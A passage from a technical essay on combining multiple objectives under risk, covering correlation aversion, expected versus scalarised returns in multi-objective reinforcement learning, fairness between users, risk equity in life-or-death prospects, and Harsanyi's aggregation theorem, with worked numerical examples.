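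The test doesn't require a common scale for the objectives. If an analyst relabels fish stocks by any increasing function and the manager's preferences stay the same, u₁₂ is multiplied by a positive number and keeps its sign. The ranking of C and D depends on which results are good or bad for each objective, but calling (9, 1) unbalanced assumes that 9 units of irrigation can be compared with 1 unit of fish.

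### Varying the correlation

To see the cases between C and D, let (9, 9) and (1, 1) each have probability (1 + c)/4, and (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have probability (1 − c)/4. Each objective still has even odds of 9 or 1, and c is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Option C is c = −1, independent shocks are c = 0 and option D is c = 1. The expected geometric mean is

(9 + 1)(1 + c)/4 + (3 + 3)(1 − c)/4 = 4 + c

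and the other scores follow in the same way.

| Score | Expected value | C | Independent | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the total | 2.047 − 0.255c | 2.303 | 2.047 | 1.792 |
| Log-sum | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| Geometric mean | 4 + c | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Nash product | 25 + 16c | 9 | 25 | 41 |
| Minimum | 3 + 2c | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The variance of the total is 32(1 + c) and the variance of the difference between the objectives is 32(1 − c). These always add up to 64, so a higher correlation c raises the variance of the total by as much as it lowers the variance of the difference. Epstein and Tanny prove more generally that greater correlation makes every positively weighted sum of the two objectives riskier, in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, and makes their difference less variable. Strong risk aversion over the total is therefore a reason to prefer less correlation, while strong imbalance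 aversion within states is a reason to prefer more.

For power means we can work out exactly which of them wins. Let g be a power mean with imbalance aversion θ, and let the outer function h have relative risk aversion R. Differentiating h(g) twice gives

u₁₂ = h′ g₁ g₂ (θ − R) / g

where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of g in each objective. Everything except θ − R is positive, so the decision-maker is correlation-averse when R is larger than θ and correlation-loving when θ is larger. The log of the total has θ = 0 and R = 1. The geometric mean has θ = 1 and R = 0, and the log-sum has 1 for both.

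Being indifferent between C and D is thus compatible with a strong dislike of both risk and imbalance, and preferring D is compatible with considerable risk aversion. At θ = 2, an outcome of (9, 1) is only as good as 1.8 on each objective, and so is C. With a logarithmic outer function, D is as good as a sure 3 on each objective, two units below its average of 5 but still well above C. The two options tie only when R reaches 2. Under the minimum, C cannot rank above D, however strong the risk aversion, because C yields a minimum of 1 in both states and D yields at least 1 in each.

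The reservoir plan gave irrigation and fish (8, 6) in a wet year and (2, 4) in a dry one. If the manager could instead hold back water for the fish until dry years, the returns would be (8, 4) and (2, 6). Each objective would still have the same odds of each return. The plan's value, measured as the equal sure return on both objectives that would be just as good, rises from 4.58 to 4.90 under the log of the total, falls from 4.88 to 4.56 under the geometric mean, and stays at 4.43 under the log-sum.

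### Where to put a loss or a risk

*A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) defines correlation aversion by a choice between risks to two objectives, wealth and health. A correlation-averse person prefers an even chance of losing some wealth or losing some health to an even chance of losing both or neither. If she has to lose some wealth in one of two equally likely states, she would rather lose it in the state where she is healthy. The definition refers only to choices, so an experimenter can use it without assuming expected utility.

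Cross-prudence and cross-temperance extend the idea from sure losses to risks. A person is cross-prudent in health if, when she must bear a zero-mean gamble on wealth, she would rather bear it when healthy than when ill. Under expected utility, this is equivalent to u₁₁₂ ≥ 0. She is cross-temperate if she would rather face two independent zero-mean gambles, one on wealth and one on health, in separate states than in the same state. This is equivalent to u₁₁₂₂ ≤ 0.

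The geometric mean fails all three tests. Suppose fish stocks are 9 or 1 with equal probability. Irrigation is 5 in one of these states and an even gamble between 9 and 1 in the other, and the manager chooses which state gets the gamble. Under the geometric mean, replacing the sure 5 with the gamble lowers the expected score by 0.71 when fish stocks are 9 and by only 0.24 when they are 1, so the manager would put the gamble in the state where fish stocks are low. Under the log of the total, the reductions are 0.04 and 0.29, so the manager would put it in the state where they are high.

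The same pattern holds for extra resources. Suppose irrigation is 5 in both states and the manager can add one unit in one of them. The log of the total rises more if the unit is added in the state where the fish are at 1. The geometric mean rises more if it is added where they are at 9, because the extra unit narrows the gap between the objectives there, from (5, 9) to (6, 9), but widens it in the other state, from (5, 1) to (6, 1). Somebody who chose the geometric mean to protect the worst-off objective might be surprised that it gives a low value to extra irrigation when the fish are failing and only irrigation can be helped.

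Eeckhoudt and colleagues do not claim that correlation aversion is rational or typical. Money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, or more to someone who can use it to make illness bearable. The same person can also be correlation-averse in some situations and correlation-loving in others. For example, someone with utility xy − ½x²y², where x and y are both between 0 and 1, is correlation-averse where xy is above ½ and correlation-loving where it is below. Peter and Rey (2022) say in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* that economists commonly assume risk aversion over wealth, risk aversion over health and correlation loving across the two. The geometric mean has all three properties, so they are consistent, which is a good reason not to follow Richard in calling correlation aversion a kind of risk aversion.

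Peter and Rey also consider objectives that people want less of, such as waiting time or deaths. Measuring one objective as a loss instead of a gain reverses the sign of u₁₂. If the fish column recorded fish lost, a positive correlation with irrigation would mean that good harvests come with heavy losses of fish, as in option C. Measuring both objectives as losses reverses the sign twice, so the test does not change.

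### Correlation and the risk premium

Correlation also affects how much a person would pay to avoid a gamble on two goods at once. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso (2023), in *Multidimensional risk aversion*, split this risk premium into two parts. The ordinal part depends only on how the person trades one good for the other when there is no risk, so it is the same for everyone with the same inner function g. The cardinal part depends on the sign and size of u₁₂. If one good rises by ε whenever the other falls by δ, and the reverse, and the person pays in units of the first good, the cardinal part is approximately

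−½ (u₁₂ / u₂) (ε − δ u₂/u₁)²

Here u₁ and u₂ are the marginal utilities of the two goods, so δu₂/u₁ is the value of the change in the second good, measured in units of the first.

In the earlier example, a person with 100 units of one good and 5 of the other faces an even gamble between (101, 4.7) and (99, 5.3). At her rate of exchange, one unit of the second good is worth 20 of the first, so a change of 0.3 is worth 6. The net change is therefore a loss worth 5 in the first outcome and a gain worth 5 in the second, and its square is 25 in both. If the changes in the two goods were worth the same, they would cancel and the square would be zero, which is why the outer function hardly matters for gambles in which the changes nearly cancel.

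The next table covers the three utility functions that Eeckhoudt and colleagues compare. Its last column gives the same kind of approximation for a gamble between (101, 5.3) and (99, 4.7), in which the goods rise and fall together.

| Utility | Ordinal part | Cardinal part | Premium, goods move oppositely | Premium, goods move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean g | 0.185 | −0.0625 | 0.1225 | 0.0625 |
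| ln g | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| −2/√g | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.216 | 0.246 |

When the goods move together, the person with the geometric mean would pay half as much to avoid the gamble, but the person with −2/√g would pay more.

### Risks to life

The same conflict appears when each objective is whether a particular person lives or dies. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that planners who judge a hazard by the number of deaths, and who also prefer to equalise individuals' risks, must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths. This conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes.

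Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so exactly one person will die. A planner who equalises the risks gives each person an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is still one, but now both people have a 25 per cent chance of dying together and a 25 per cent chance of both surviving. A planner who approves of this change accepts a gamble over the number of deaths in place of a certain number with the same average.

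*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a follow-up note in the same journal, describes a version of the choice in which either one of N people, not yet identified, is certain to die, or each faces an independent 1/N risk of death. When N is large, the independent risks give about a 37 per cent chance of no deaths, 37 per cent of one and 26 per cent of more than one. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe, so they leaned towards the single certain death.

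This version also shows where the argument is weak. If everyone is equally likely to be the unidentified victim, everyone has a risk of 1/N, so choosing the certain death does not make the risk less equal. A planner who counts only deaths cannot distinguish this case from one in which the victim is a known person, because one person dies in both.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, trace the conflict to Keeney's assumption that the risks are independent. In their example, one person starts with a 1/2 risk of death and the other with a 1/4 risk, and a planner equalises them at 3/8. The expected number of deaths is 3/4 in every case. The second row below adds the case where the equalised risks are independent.

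| Risks | Correlation | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 0.391 | 0.469 | 0.141 |
| 3/8 each | −0.07 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |

When two people's risks of death are independent, equalising them raises the chance that both die, as Keeney's result implies. A slight negative correlation cancels this increase, and a strong one rules out a double death. For two people with fixed individual risks, Bernard and colleagues prove that a higher correlation, a higher chance of two deaths and a more catastrophic distribution of deaths are equivalent. They add that it isn't obvious that society should be averse to catastrophe.

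Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, also start with two people facing independent risks, then extend the analysis to dependent risks and larger groups. They find that there are more ways to respect both aims about people's chances and aims about final results when the only outcomes are life and death than when welfare can take many values. The row with a correlation of −0.6 is one example, since the two people have equal chances and never both die.

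But it does badly by another standard of fairness. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes equity in the process that exposes people to risk from equity in who eventually dies. All the rows with equal risks do equally well on the process. But at a correlation of −0.6, there is a 75 per cent chance that exactly one person dies, and at a correlation of 1, that never happens. A planner who equalises the chances must therefore choose between avoiding a double death and having both people share the same fate. As long as somebody may die, reducing the chance that both die raises the chance that only one does.

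### Many objectives with independent shocks

The choice between C and D becomes more extreme when there are many objectives. Suppose each of n objectives independently gets 9 or 1 with even odds. The average return over the objectives still has a mean of 5, but its variance is 16/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The minimum is 9 only if every objective gets 9, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected value is 1 + 8/2ⁿ.

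The table shows the sure return that, if earned on every objective, would be as good as the gamble. The first row also applies to any number of objectives that all move together.

| Number of objectives | Log of the total | Log-sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.87 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.83 | 3 | 3.19 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 3 | 3.02 | 1.00 |

Adding independent objectives makes the gamble better under the log of the total and worse under the geometric mean and the minimum. With 100 objectives, roughly half get 9 and half get 1 in almost every state, so the decision-maker can predict the mix of returns fairly well, but not which objectives will get 1. Nearly all of the risk has become imbalance, so for a fixed outer function, attitudes to risk hardly matter and the inner function determines the result. When all objectives move together, there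 is no imbalance, and the result depends only on the outer function.

The Nash product is an exception because its outer function changes with the number of objectives, n. For independent shocks, the expected product is 5ⁿ, the same as for a sure 5 on each objective. The outer function becomes more risk-seeking as n grows, which exactly offsets the product's aversion to imbalance.

The minimum in this example can't go below 1. If the shocks have no floor, the expected minimum keeps falling as objectives are added. For independent, normally distributed returns with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is about 3.5 with 10 objectives, 2.5 with 100 and 1.8 with 1,000. A designer who maximises the expected minimum over many objectives therefore has a strong reason to make their returns move together, even when no individual objective gains from it.

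The opposite strategy, hedging one objective against another as in C, is harder with many objectives. Among three objectives that can each get only 9 or 1, at least two must get the same result in every state. If every pair among n objectives has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.01 for 101 objectives. Positive correlation has no such limit, and even a small amount stops the risk from averaging out. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the variance of the average return over 100 objectives is 3.3, compared with 0.16 when they are independent.

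Bernard and colleagues point out that pairwise correlations are also not enough to describe the dependence once there are more than two objectives. Suppose three objectives get (9, 9, 9), (9, 1, 1), (1, 9, 1) or (1, 1, 9), each with probability 1/4. Every pair is independent, and the expected minimum is 3. Swapping the 9s and 1s leaves every pair independent and each objective's odds the same, but now at least one objective always gets 1, so the minimum is always 1. If all three objectives were fully independent with the same odds, the expected minimum would be 2. An analyst who knew only each objective's odds and the pairwise correlations could not tell whether the expected minimum was 1, 2 or 3.

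## Should returns be averaged before or after they are aggregated?

Nearly all the expected scores so far were calculated by aggregating the objectives within each state and then averaging over states. If W is the aggregator and x is the return vector, this is E[W(x)]. The reverse order averages each objective over states and then aggregates the averages, which gives W(E[x]). In reinforcement learning, E[W(x)] is called the expected scalarised return (ESR) and W(E[x]) the scalarised expected return (SER), where scalarising a vector means turning it into one number.

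The order makes no difference if W is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[w₁x₁ + w₂x₂] = w₁E[x₁] + w₂E[x₂]

If averaging before or after aggregating gives the same result for every 50–50 gamble between two return vectors, then W at the midpoint of any two vectors equals the average of its values at those vectors. The only continuous aggregators that satisfy this are weighted sums, possibly with an added constant.

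If W is concave, the ESR score E[W(x)] is never higher than the SER score W(E[x]), by Jensen's inequality. The log-sum, geometric mean, minimum and soft-min are concave, but the Nash product is not. For two objectives, the product's ESR score minus its SER score is the covariance of the returns, which is −16 for option C and +16 for option D. The product's SER score is 25 for both options.

### What averaging first leaves out

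Under the log-sum, the four options score as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average returns | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Log-sum of the averages (SER) | 3.219 | 2.197 | 3.219 | 3.219 |
| Average of the log-sums (ESR) | 3.219 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.197 |

SER penalises only B, where one objective does better than the other on average. It would not penalise the gambles in C and D even if each objective's return were 10 or 0 instead of 9 or 1.

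Correlation between the objectives has no effect under SER either, since it doesn't change their averages. The outer function h also has no effect on the ranking, because it acts on a single sure number. The log-sum, the geometric mean and the Nash product, which ranked D differently under ESR, therefore rank all options identically under SER. A designer who chooses a more concave W to make an SER agent more cautious will only make it more averse to imbalance between the averages.

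Welfare economists also evaluate prospects before aggregating them, but their ex ante evaluation usually allows for risk aversion. It has the form W(E[v(x)]), where v is each objective's utility function, or each person's if the objectives are people. To stay on the scale of returns, we can replace each objective's gamble with its certainty equivalent and aggregate those. If v is the square root, an even gamble between 9 and 1 is as good as a sure 4, so C and D both become (4, 4). In the table below, we aggregate the certainty equivalents with the geometric mean.

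| v | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (SER) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Square root | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Logarithm | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row matches ESR under the log-sum, which sums the expected logarithms of the returns. In both words and code, this is easy to confuse with summing the logarithms of the expected returns, which ignores risk.

C and D tie in every row, whatever v is, because each objective has the same odds in both. Ex ante evaluation can therefore account for risk to each objective, but not for whether the objectives do well together or at each other's expense. The objection that SER ignores imbalance within states applies to all ex ante evaluation, but the objection that it ignores risk does not.

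### The dispute over fairness

Fan and colleagues make the second objection. They compare two policies, or rules for choosing actions, that serve two users. One yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal odds, and the other always yields (0.5 − e, 0.5 − e), where e is small. Under SER with the geometric mean, the random policy scores 0.5, which is higher than the other policy's 0.5 − e, although the geometric mean is 0 in every episode. Under ESR, the random policy scores 0 and the other policy still scores 0.5 − e. Fan and colleagues choose ESR because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in each episode and fair only on average.

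The zeros make this example unnecessarily extreme. Under ESR, the agent would prefer any sure positive amount for both users, even (0.01, 0.01), to the random policy. If the losing user got 0.1 rather than 0, the random policy would be as good as a sure 0.32 for each user, which is still well below the policy's average of 0.55 for each. The objection still holds, but how much an agent should give up to avoid the random policy depends heavily on the aggregator and on where zero is set.

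Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They write that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that an agent must maximise the welfare of its expected returns. They aggregate returns with the generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks the returns and gives lower ones larger weights. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, returns of (9, 1) score 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 9 = 3.67.

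They give no proof at that point. Non-linearity explains why the two orders differ, but not which is fairer. The properties that Siddique and colleagues require of a welfare function W (efficiency, impartiality and equity) don't show which is fairer either, because they are conditions on how W ranks vectors, and W can satisfy them whether its input is a vector of expected returns or the returns of one episode.

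A better argument for their position is that ESR doesn't guarantee fairness, if fairness means that nobody should do badly on average. Suppose an agent can choose either option C or a policy that yields (9.1, 1) every time. Under ESR the policy scores higher, 3.70 to 3.67, although it gives the second user 1 in every episode for the sake of an extra 0.1 for the first. Under SER, C scores higher, 5 to 3.70.

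But SER fails the other test just as clearly. If the 9s in option C are raised to 9.1, SER prefers it to a sure (5, 5), even though somebody gets 1 in every episode. Each side is right about its own notion of fairness. Fan and colleagues assume that a good result in one episode cannot make up for a bad one in another. Siddique and colleagues must assume either that it can or that an equal chance is itself a form of equal treatment, as some philosophers argue about tossing a coin for an indivisible good.

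Papers do not always agree on which objective a method optimises. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), also maximises the Gini welfare of expected returns, but lists Fan's method as an example of SER. Fan's stated objective is expected welfare, as the later paper reports.

### One run or many

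The usual advice is to use ESR if the policy will run once and SER if it will run many times. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, illustrate ESR with the medical treatment of a patient who cares about her own recovery and side-effects. Their example for SER is a mining company that supplies several resources and cares about the average amount of each.

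They caution that somebody who commutes every day runs the same policy many times but may still care about each journey. A mixture of quick, comfortable trips and long, miserable ones can be worse than its average suggests. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) nevertheless illustrates SER with a commuter who wants to minimise average travel time over months or years. If her utility is linear in travel time, the two orders give the same result, so the example cannot favour either.

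The choice therefore depends on whether the decision-maker's utility is a function of the average over runs. If it is, the right score for N runs is the expected value of W applied to their average return vector. This is ESR when N is 1, and it approaches SER as N grows, provided the runs are independent and W is well-behaved.

Take option C under the log-sum. With two runs, there is a 1/4 chance of getting (9, 1) twice and a 1/4 chance of getting (1, 9) twice. In the remaining half of cases the runs offset each other and average (5, 5). The expected score is

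½ × 2.197 + ½ × 3.219 = 2.708

The table continues the calculation and adds the minimum for comparison.

| Runs averaged | Log-sum | Equal sure return with that log-sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.197 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.708 | 3.87 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.004 | 4.49 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.148 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| 100 | 3.212 | 4.98 | 4.68 |
| Limit (SER) | 3.219 | 5 | 5 |

Under the log-sum, D scores the same as C for every N. B stays at 2.197 because repetition doesn't remove an imbalance that goes the same way each time.

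Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) formalise this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. They study objectives that depend non-linearly on how often an agent visits each situation. Returns are weighted sums of those frequencies, so a concave aggregator of returns is a special case. They point out that researchers usually optimise the infinite-trials objective, the counterpart of SER, although every real agent has a finite number of trials. For example, a trading strategy has only one real history, and a robot trained in simulation may have to succeed in a single real episode.

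Their main theorem bounds the loss when an agent gets only n trials but adopts the policy that is best for infinitely many. With high probability, the loss compared with the best policy for n trials is at most a constant divided by √n. The constant grows with the length of an episode, the number of situations and the steepness of the objective. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss in a particular problem may be much smaller.

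Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, add a lower limit on the gap between a policy's two scores. For discounted returns, and for objectives with at least a certain amount of curvature everywhere, the gap is at least proportional to the variance of a single trial divided by the number of trials. For option C under the log-sum, the same inequality gives a gap of at least 0.2/N, and the true gap is about 0.64/N when N is large. Under the minimum, the gap shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√N, because the minimum has a kink where the two averages are equal.

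Santos and colleagues show that the problem can persist even if each trial goes on forever, contrary to what Mutti and colleagues had suggested. In the counterexample, the agent's first action sends it permanently into one of two situations, so an endless trial is as lopsided as a short one. Long trials help only if the agent can go back and serve the neglected objective.

More trials don't always bring the score close to SER. In Fan's example, the random policy has a 2^(1−N) probability of giving one of the users nothing in all N episodes. This probability is tiny for large N, but it still makes the expected log-sum minus infinity for every finite N, whereas SER gives −1.39. The theorem of Mutti and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires an objective with bounded slope. The gap is smaller under the geometric mean, where the score is 0 for one episode, 0.25 for two and 0.47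 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

### When averaging over runs is legitimate

SER is appropriate only if a surplus in one run can make up for a shortfall in another. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a cook has a limited time to gather fish and wood for a feast, and grilling one fish takes two units of wood. If the cook tosses a coin to decide whether to gather only fish or only wood, the policy does reasonably well under SER, because on average the cook has some of each. Under ESR it scores zero, because every feast lacks either fish or wood. If the cook could freeze the fish and store the wood, SER would be a sensible approximation over many feasts.

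For SER to be appropriate, the runs also have to affect the same people or objectives. Using one treatment policy for thousands of hospital patients doesn't justify SER, because each patient gets only one run. If half of them recover with terrible side-effects and the other half have no side-effects and stay ill, the hospital's averages look balanced, although no patient has a balanced result.

Outcomes in different years must also be independent. If the weather in the first year determines which objective does well in every later year, option C is worth 2.197 however many years the manager averages over. Nor can a bad run be allowed to end the series, because a reservoir manager cannot offset a bad year for fish with a better one next year if the stock has died out.

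When these conditions hold only in part, a designer can use the score for N runs, with N anywhere between one and infinity, and can choose N to match the period over which one result can compensate for another. If farmers can store grain for two years and fish stocks take two years to recover, averaging over two years is easier to defend than either extreme.

If an agent can choose which objective to favour, it can balance them better by alternating than by repeating an unbalanced gamble. Suppose it tosses a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) in each of two runs. The expected log-sum of its average return is 2.708. If it alternates instead, its average return is certain to be (5, 5), which scores 3.219. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household with different tastes, and should take account of who got their favourite in earlier weeks.

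### Randomising and remembering

Randomising between policies can help under SER because SER averages their return vectors before applying W. Under the log-sum, a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 3.219, while either policy alone scores 2.197.

Under ESR, a coin toss between two policies scores

p × (score of one) + (1 − p) × (score of the other)

Tossing a coin between the two policies can never score higher than the better one, though it does no harm if they tie. The same argument covers agents that randomise at every step, provided they can remember what has happened, because each such policy is equivalent to a random choice among policies that never randomise. An ESR agent does need memory, because its best action can depend on what it has already collected. With five steps left, a cook who already has two fish should gather wood, while one who has none should keep fishing for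 a while.

A small example separates the two needs. At each step an agent gives one unit to one of two objectives, and each unit counts half as much as the one before, so the total available is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An agent that gives the first unit to the first objective and all later units to the second gets (1, 1), with a geometric mean of 1. An agent without memory or a clock cannot follow that plan. If it tosses a fair coin at every step, its expected returns are (1, 1), so it scores the full 1 under SER. But in a single run the first objective's total can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the expected geometric mean is only 0.785.

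Under Fan's objective, the best action depends on the rewards accumulated so far in the episode. Siddique and colleagues say the same about their method, but under their objective, an agent that can randomise and knows the time can ignore past rewards. If it chooses each action, in each situation and at each time, with the same overall frequency as the policy that uses past rewards, all the expected returns stay the same, and so does the SER score.

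### When does an optimal policy exist?

With non-linear aggregators, even a simple problem may have no best policy. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, Rodriguez-Soto examines whether each criterion has a policy that is best from a given starting situation, and whether it has a single policy that is best from every starting situation.

A utility function that always rises with each return is not enough for either. In his SER example, the agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility of the expected returns (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. Choosing (1, 0) with probability p > 0 gives a utility of 2 − p/2, which rises as p shrinks. At p = 0 the bonus disappears and utility drops to 1, so no value of p is optimal.

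In the ESR example, the agent can earn 1 on the first objective or 1,000 on the second at each step, and each later step counts a tenth as much as the one before. Utility is the total if both returns are positive and slightly negative otherwise. The agent therefore has to serve the first objective at some point, but it always gains by putting this off. Doing it at the first step gives 112.1, at the second 1,011.2 and at the third 1,101.1. Rodriguez-Soto says that all memoryless policies here have negative utility. This is wrong for policies that randomise, because an agent with any fixed chance of serving the first objective at each step will almost surely do so eventually. His conclusion still holds, because no policy reaches the upper limit of 1,111.1.

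| Utility function | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing | There may be no best policy from any start | There may be no best policy from any start |
| Continuous | From each start, some memoryless policy is best, though it may have to randomise | Rodriguez-Soto claims the same, on an unproved assumption |
| Increasing function of a weighted sum | One policy is best from every start, without memory or randomising | There may be no policy that is best from every start |
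| Weighted sum | One policy is best from every start, without memory or randomising | One policy is best from every start, without memory or randomising |

The SER result holds for continuous functions because the expected return vectors that an agent can achieve form a closed and bounded region with finitely many corners, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a region. The result covers the geometric mean, the minimum and the soft-min. It also covers the log-sum if all returns stay above zero.

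The corresponding ESR claim is false as stated. It assumes that any return an agent with memory could get is also a possible return of some memoryless policy. Rodriguez-Soto conjectures this but does not prove it, and his argument then compares memoryless policies only with one another. The example with halving units satisfies the assumption, because (1, 1) is among the possible returns of the coin-tossing agent. But no memoryless policy achieves the optimal score of 1, because none can produce (1, 1) reliably. Since the geometric mean is continuous, the example refutes the claim. A weaker version that allows memory seems to hold, because with discounting the distant future hardly affects a continuous score.

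Finding one policy that is best from every start is harder under both criteria. Suppose an agent first receives (4, 0) and then chooses between (5, 1) and (1, 4). Over the whole episode, choosing (1, 4) is better because it gives a total of (5, 4), with a product of 20, while choosing (5, 1) gives (9, 1), with a product of 9. Judged from the second step alone, (5, 1) is better, with a product of 5 against 4. Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is optimal at the start but not when judged afresh from a later situation. The conflict in this example arises only because the later judgement leaves out the 4 units that the first objective already has. If those units are included, (1, 4) is the better choice at both points.

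The third row of the table covers functions such as the log of the total. With these, ESR can run into the same conflict even with a single objective. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the agent must choose between a sure 9 and an even gamble between 16 and 4. The gamble is as good as a sure 8, so the agent should refuse it. If the agent has already earned 10, the choice is between 19 and an even gamble between 26 and 14. That gamble is as good as a sure 19.08, so the agent should accept it. Under SER the agent should accept the gamble in both cases, because its expected total is higher, at 10 compared with 9 in the first case and 20 compared with 19 in the second.

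## What does Harsanyi's theorem imply for combining objectives?

Ex ante evaluation judges each objective by its own prospects, while ESR scores each state as a whole and then averages. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a ranking can respect both ideas only if it follows a weighted sum of utilities. His paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, is about the individuals in a society, so suppose for now that the two objectives in options A to D are the welfare of a farmer and the welfare of a fisher. The theorem has three premises:

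- Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If every individual finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if somebody also finds it better, it is better overall.

The axioms say that the ranking is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps, and that it obeys independence: adding the same chance of a third option to two others doesn't change which of them is better. It follows that the overall utility V of an outcome has the form

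V = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

where uᵢ is individual i's utility function and every weight is positive. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that a weaker Pareto principle, which covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, already gives this formula, but then the weights can have any sign.

### A proof for two objectives

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an elementary proof that relies on a comparison like the one between C and D. Take any two returns x and x′ for the farmer and any two returns y and y′ for the fisher. One option gives an even chance of (x, y) or (x′, y′), and the other an even chance of (x, y′) or (x′, y). The farmer gets x or x′ at even odds under both options, and the fisher gets y or y′. Both are therefore indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the options are equally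 good overall. Since the overall ranking follows expected utility, we can write this as

V(x, y) + V(x′, y′) = V(x, y′) + V(x′, y)

Now fix x′ and y′ at some reference level, such as 1, and rearrange:

V(x, y) = V(x, 1) + V(1, y) − V(1, 1)

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so V is additive. (This much is the correlation neutrality that Epstein and Tanny studied.)

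The last step is to show that the term for x is the farmer's own utility function. When y is fixed at 1, the fisher is indifferent among all gambles over x, so by the Pareto principle the overall ranking of these gambles is the farmer's ranking. V(x, 1) and u₁(x) are then expected-utility functions for the same ranking, so they can differ only in unit and zero. The same argument applies to y.

The proof assumes that every combination of returns is possible, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) has a similar premise. The theorem also holds without this assumption. Greaves states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The weights may then not be unique. For example, if the farmer and the fisher had the same utility in every possible outcome, only the sum of their weights would matter.

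### What is left to decide

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's method also shows that the premises leave few judgements open. Let V be 1 at (9, 9) and 0 at (1, 1), and let each individual's utility be 1 at a return of 9 and 0 at a return of 1. Suppose the farmer finds a certain return of 3 as good as an even chance of 9 or 1, so u₁(3) = ½, while the fisher is risk-neutral, so u₂(5) = ½.

A planner then has to answer one question: what chance of (9, 9), with (1, 1) otherwise, is as good as a sure (9, 1)? If the answer is 60 per cent, the farmer's weight is 0.6. The fisher's must be 0.4, because C and D tie. The overall utility of (3, 5) is now

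0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = ½

and any other outcome follows in the same way. The planner never gets to say how much the gap between 9 and 1 matters in itself. The weights express how much each individual counts, and the curvature of each term comes from that individual's attitude to gambles.

Harsanyi's premises also settle the constant k in Keeney's formula, which must be zero.

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version for infinite populations could not guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function had a meaning of its own. Doubling the farmer's utility numbers and halving her weight leaves every choice the same. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that each observer would have a personal set of weights. He later chose the utility scales so that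 all the weights were equal, which none of his premises justifies. Jake Nebel describes a different reading of the theorem by the philosopher John Broome, in which we compare two people's welfare by first judging whether a benefit to one counts for more than a benefit to the other.

### Which aggregators satisfy the premises?

The expected geometric mean breaks the Pareto principle because it is 5 for D and 3 for C, although each individual has the same odds in both. The conflict is sharper if we improve C for everyone, so that it gives (9.5, 1.5) or (1.5, 9.5) at even odds. The farmer and the fisher then both prefer C to D, whatever their attitudes to risk, since each has an even chance of 9.5 or 1.5 instead of 9 or 1. But the expected geometric mean of the improved C is only 3.77, so D still ranks higher. D also ranks higher under the Nash product and the soft-min.

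A strong dislike of risk in the total also violates the principle, by favoring C when both individuals prefer D. If D gives (9.5, 9.5) or (1.5, 1.5), both individuals prefer it to the original C, but the expected log of the total is 2.02 for the improved D and 2.30 for C.

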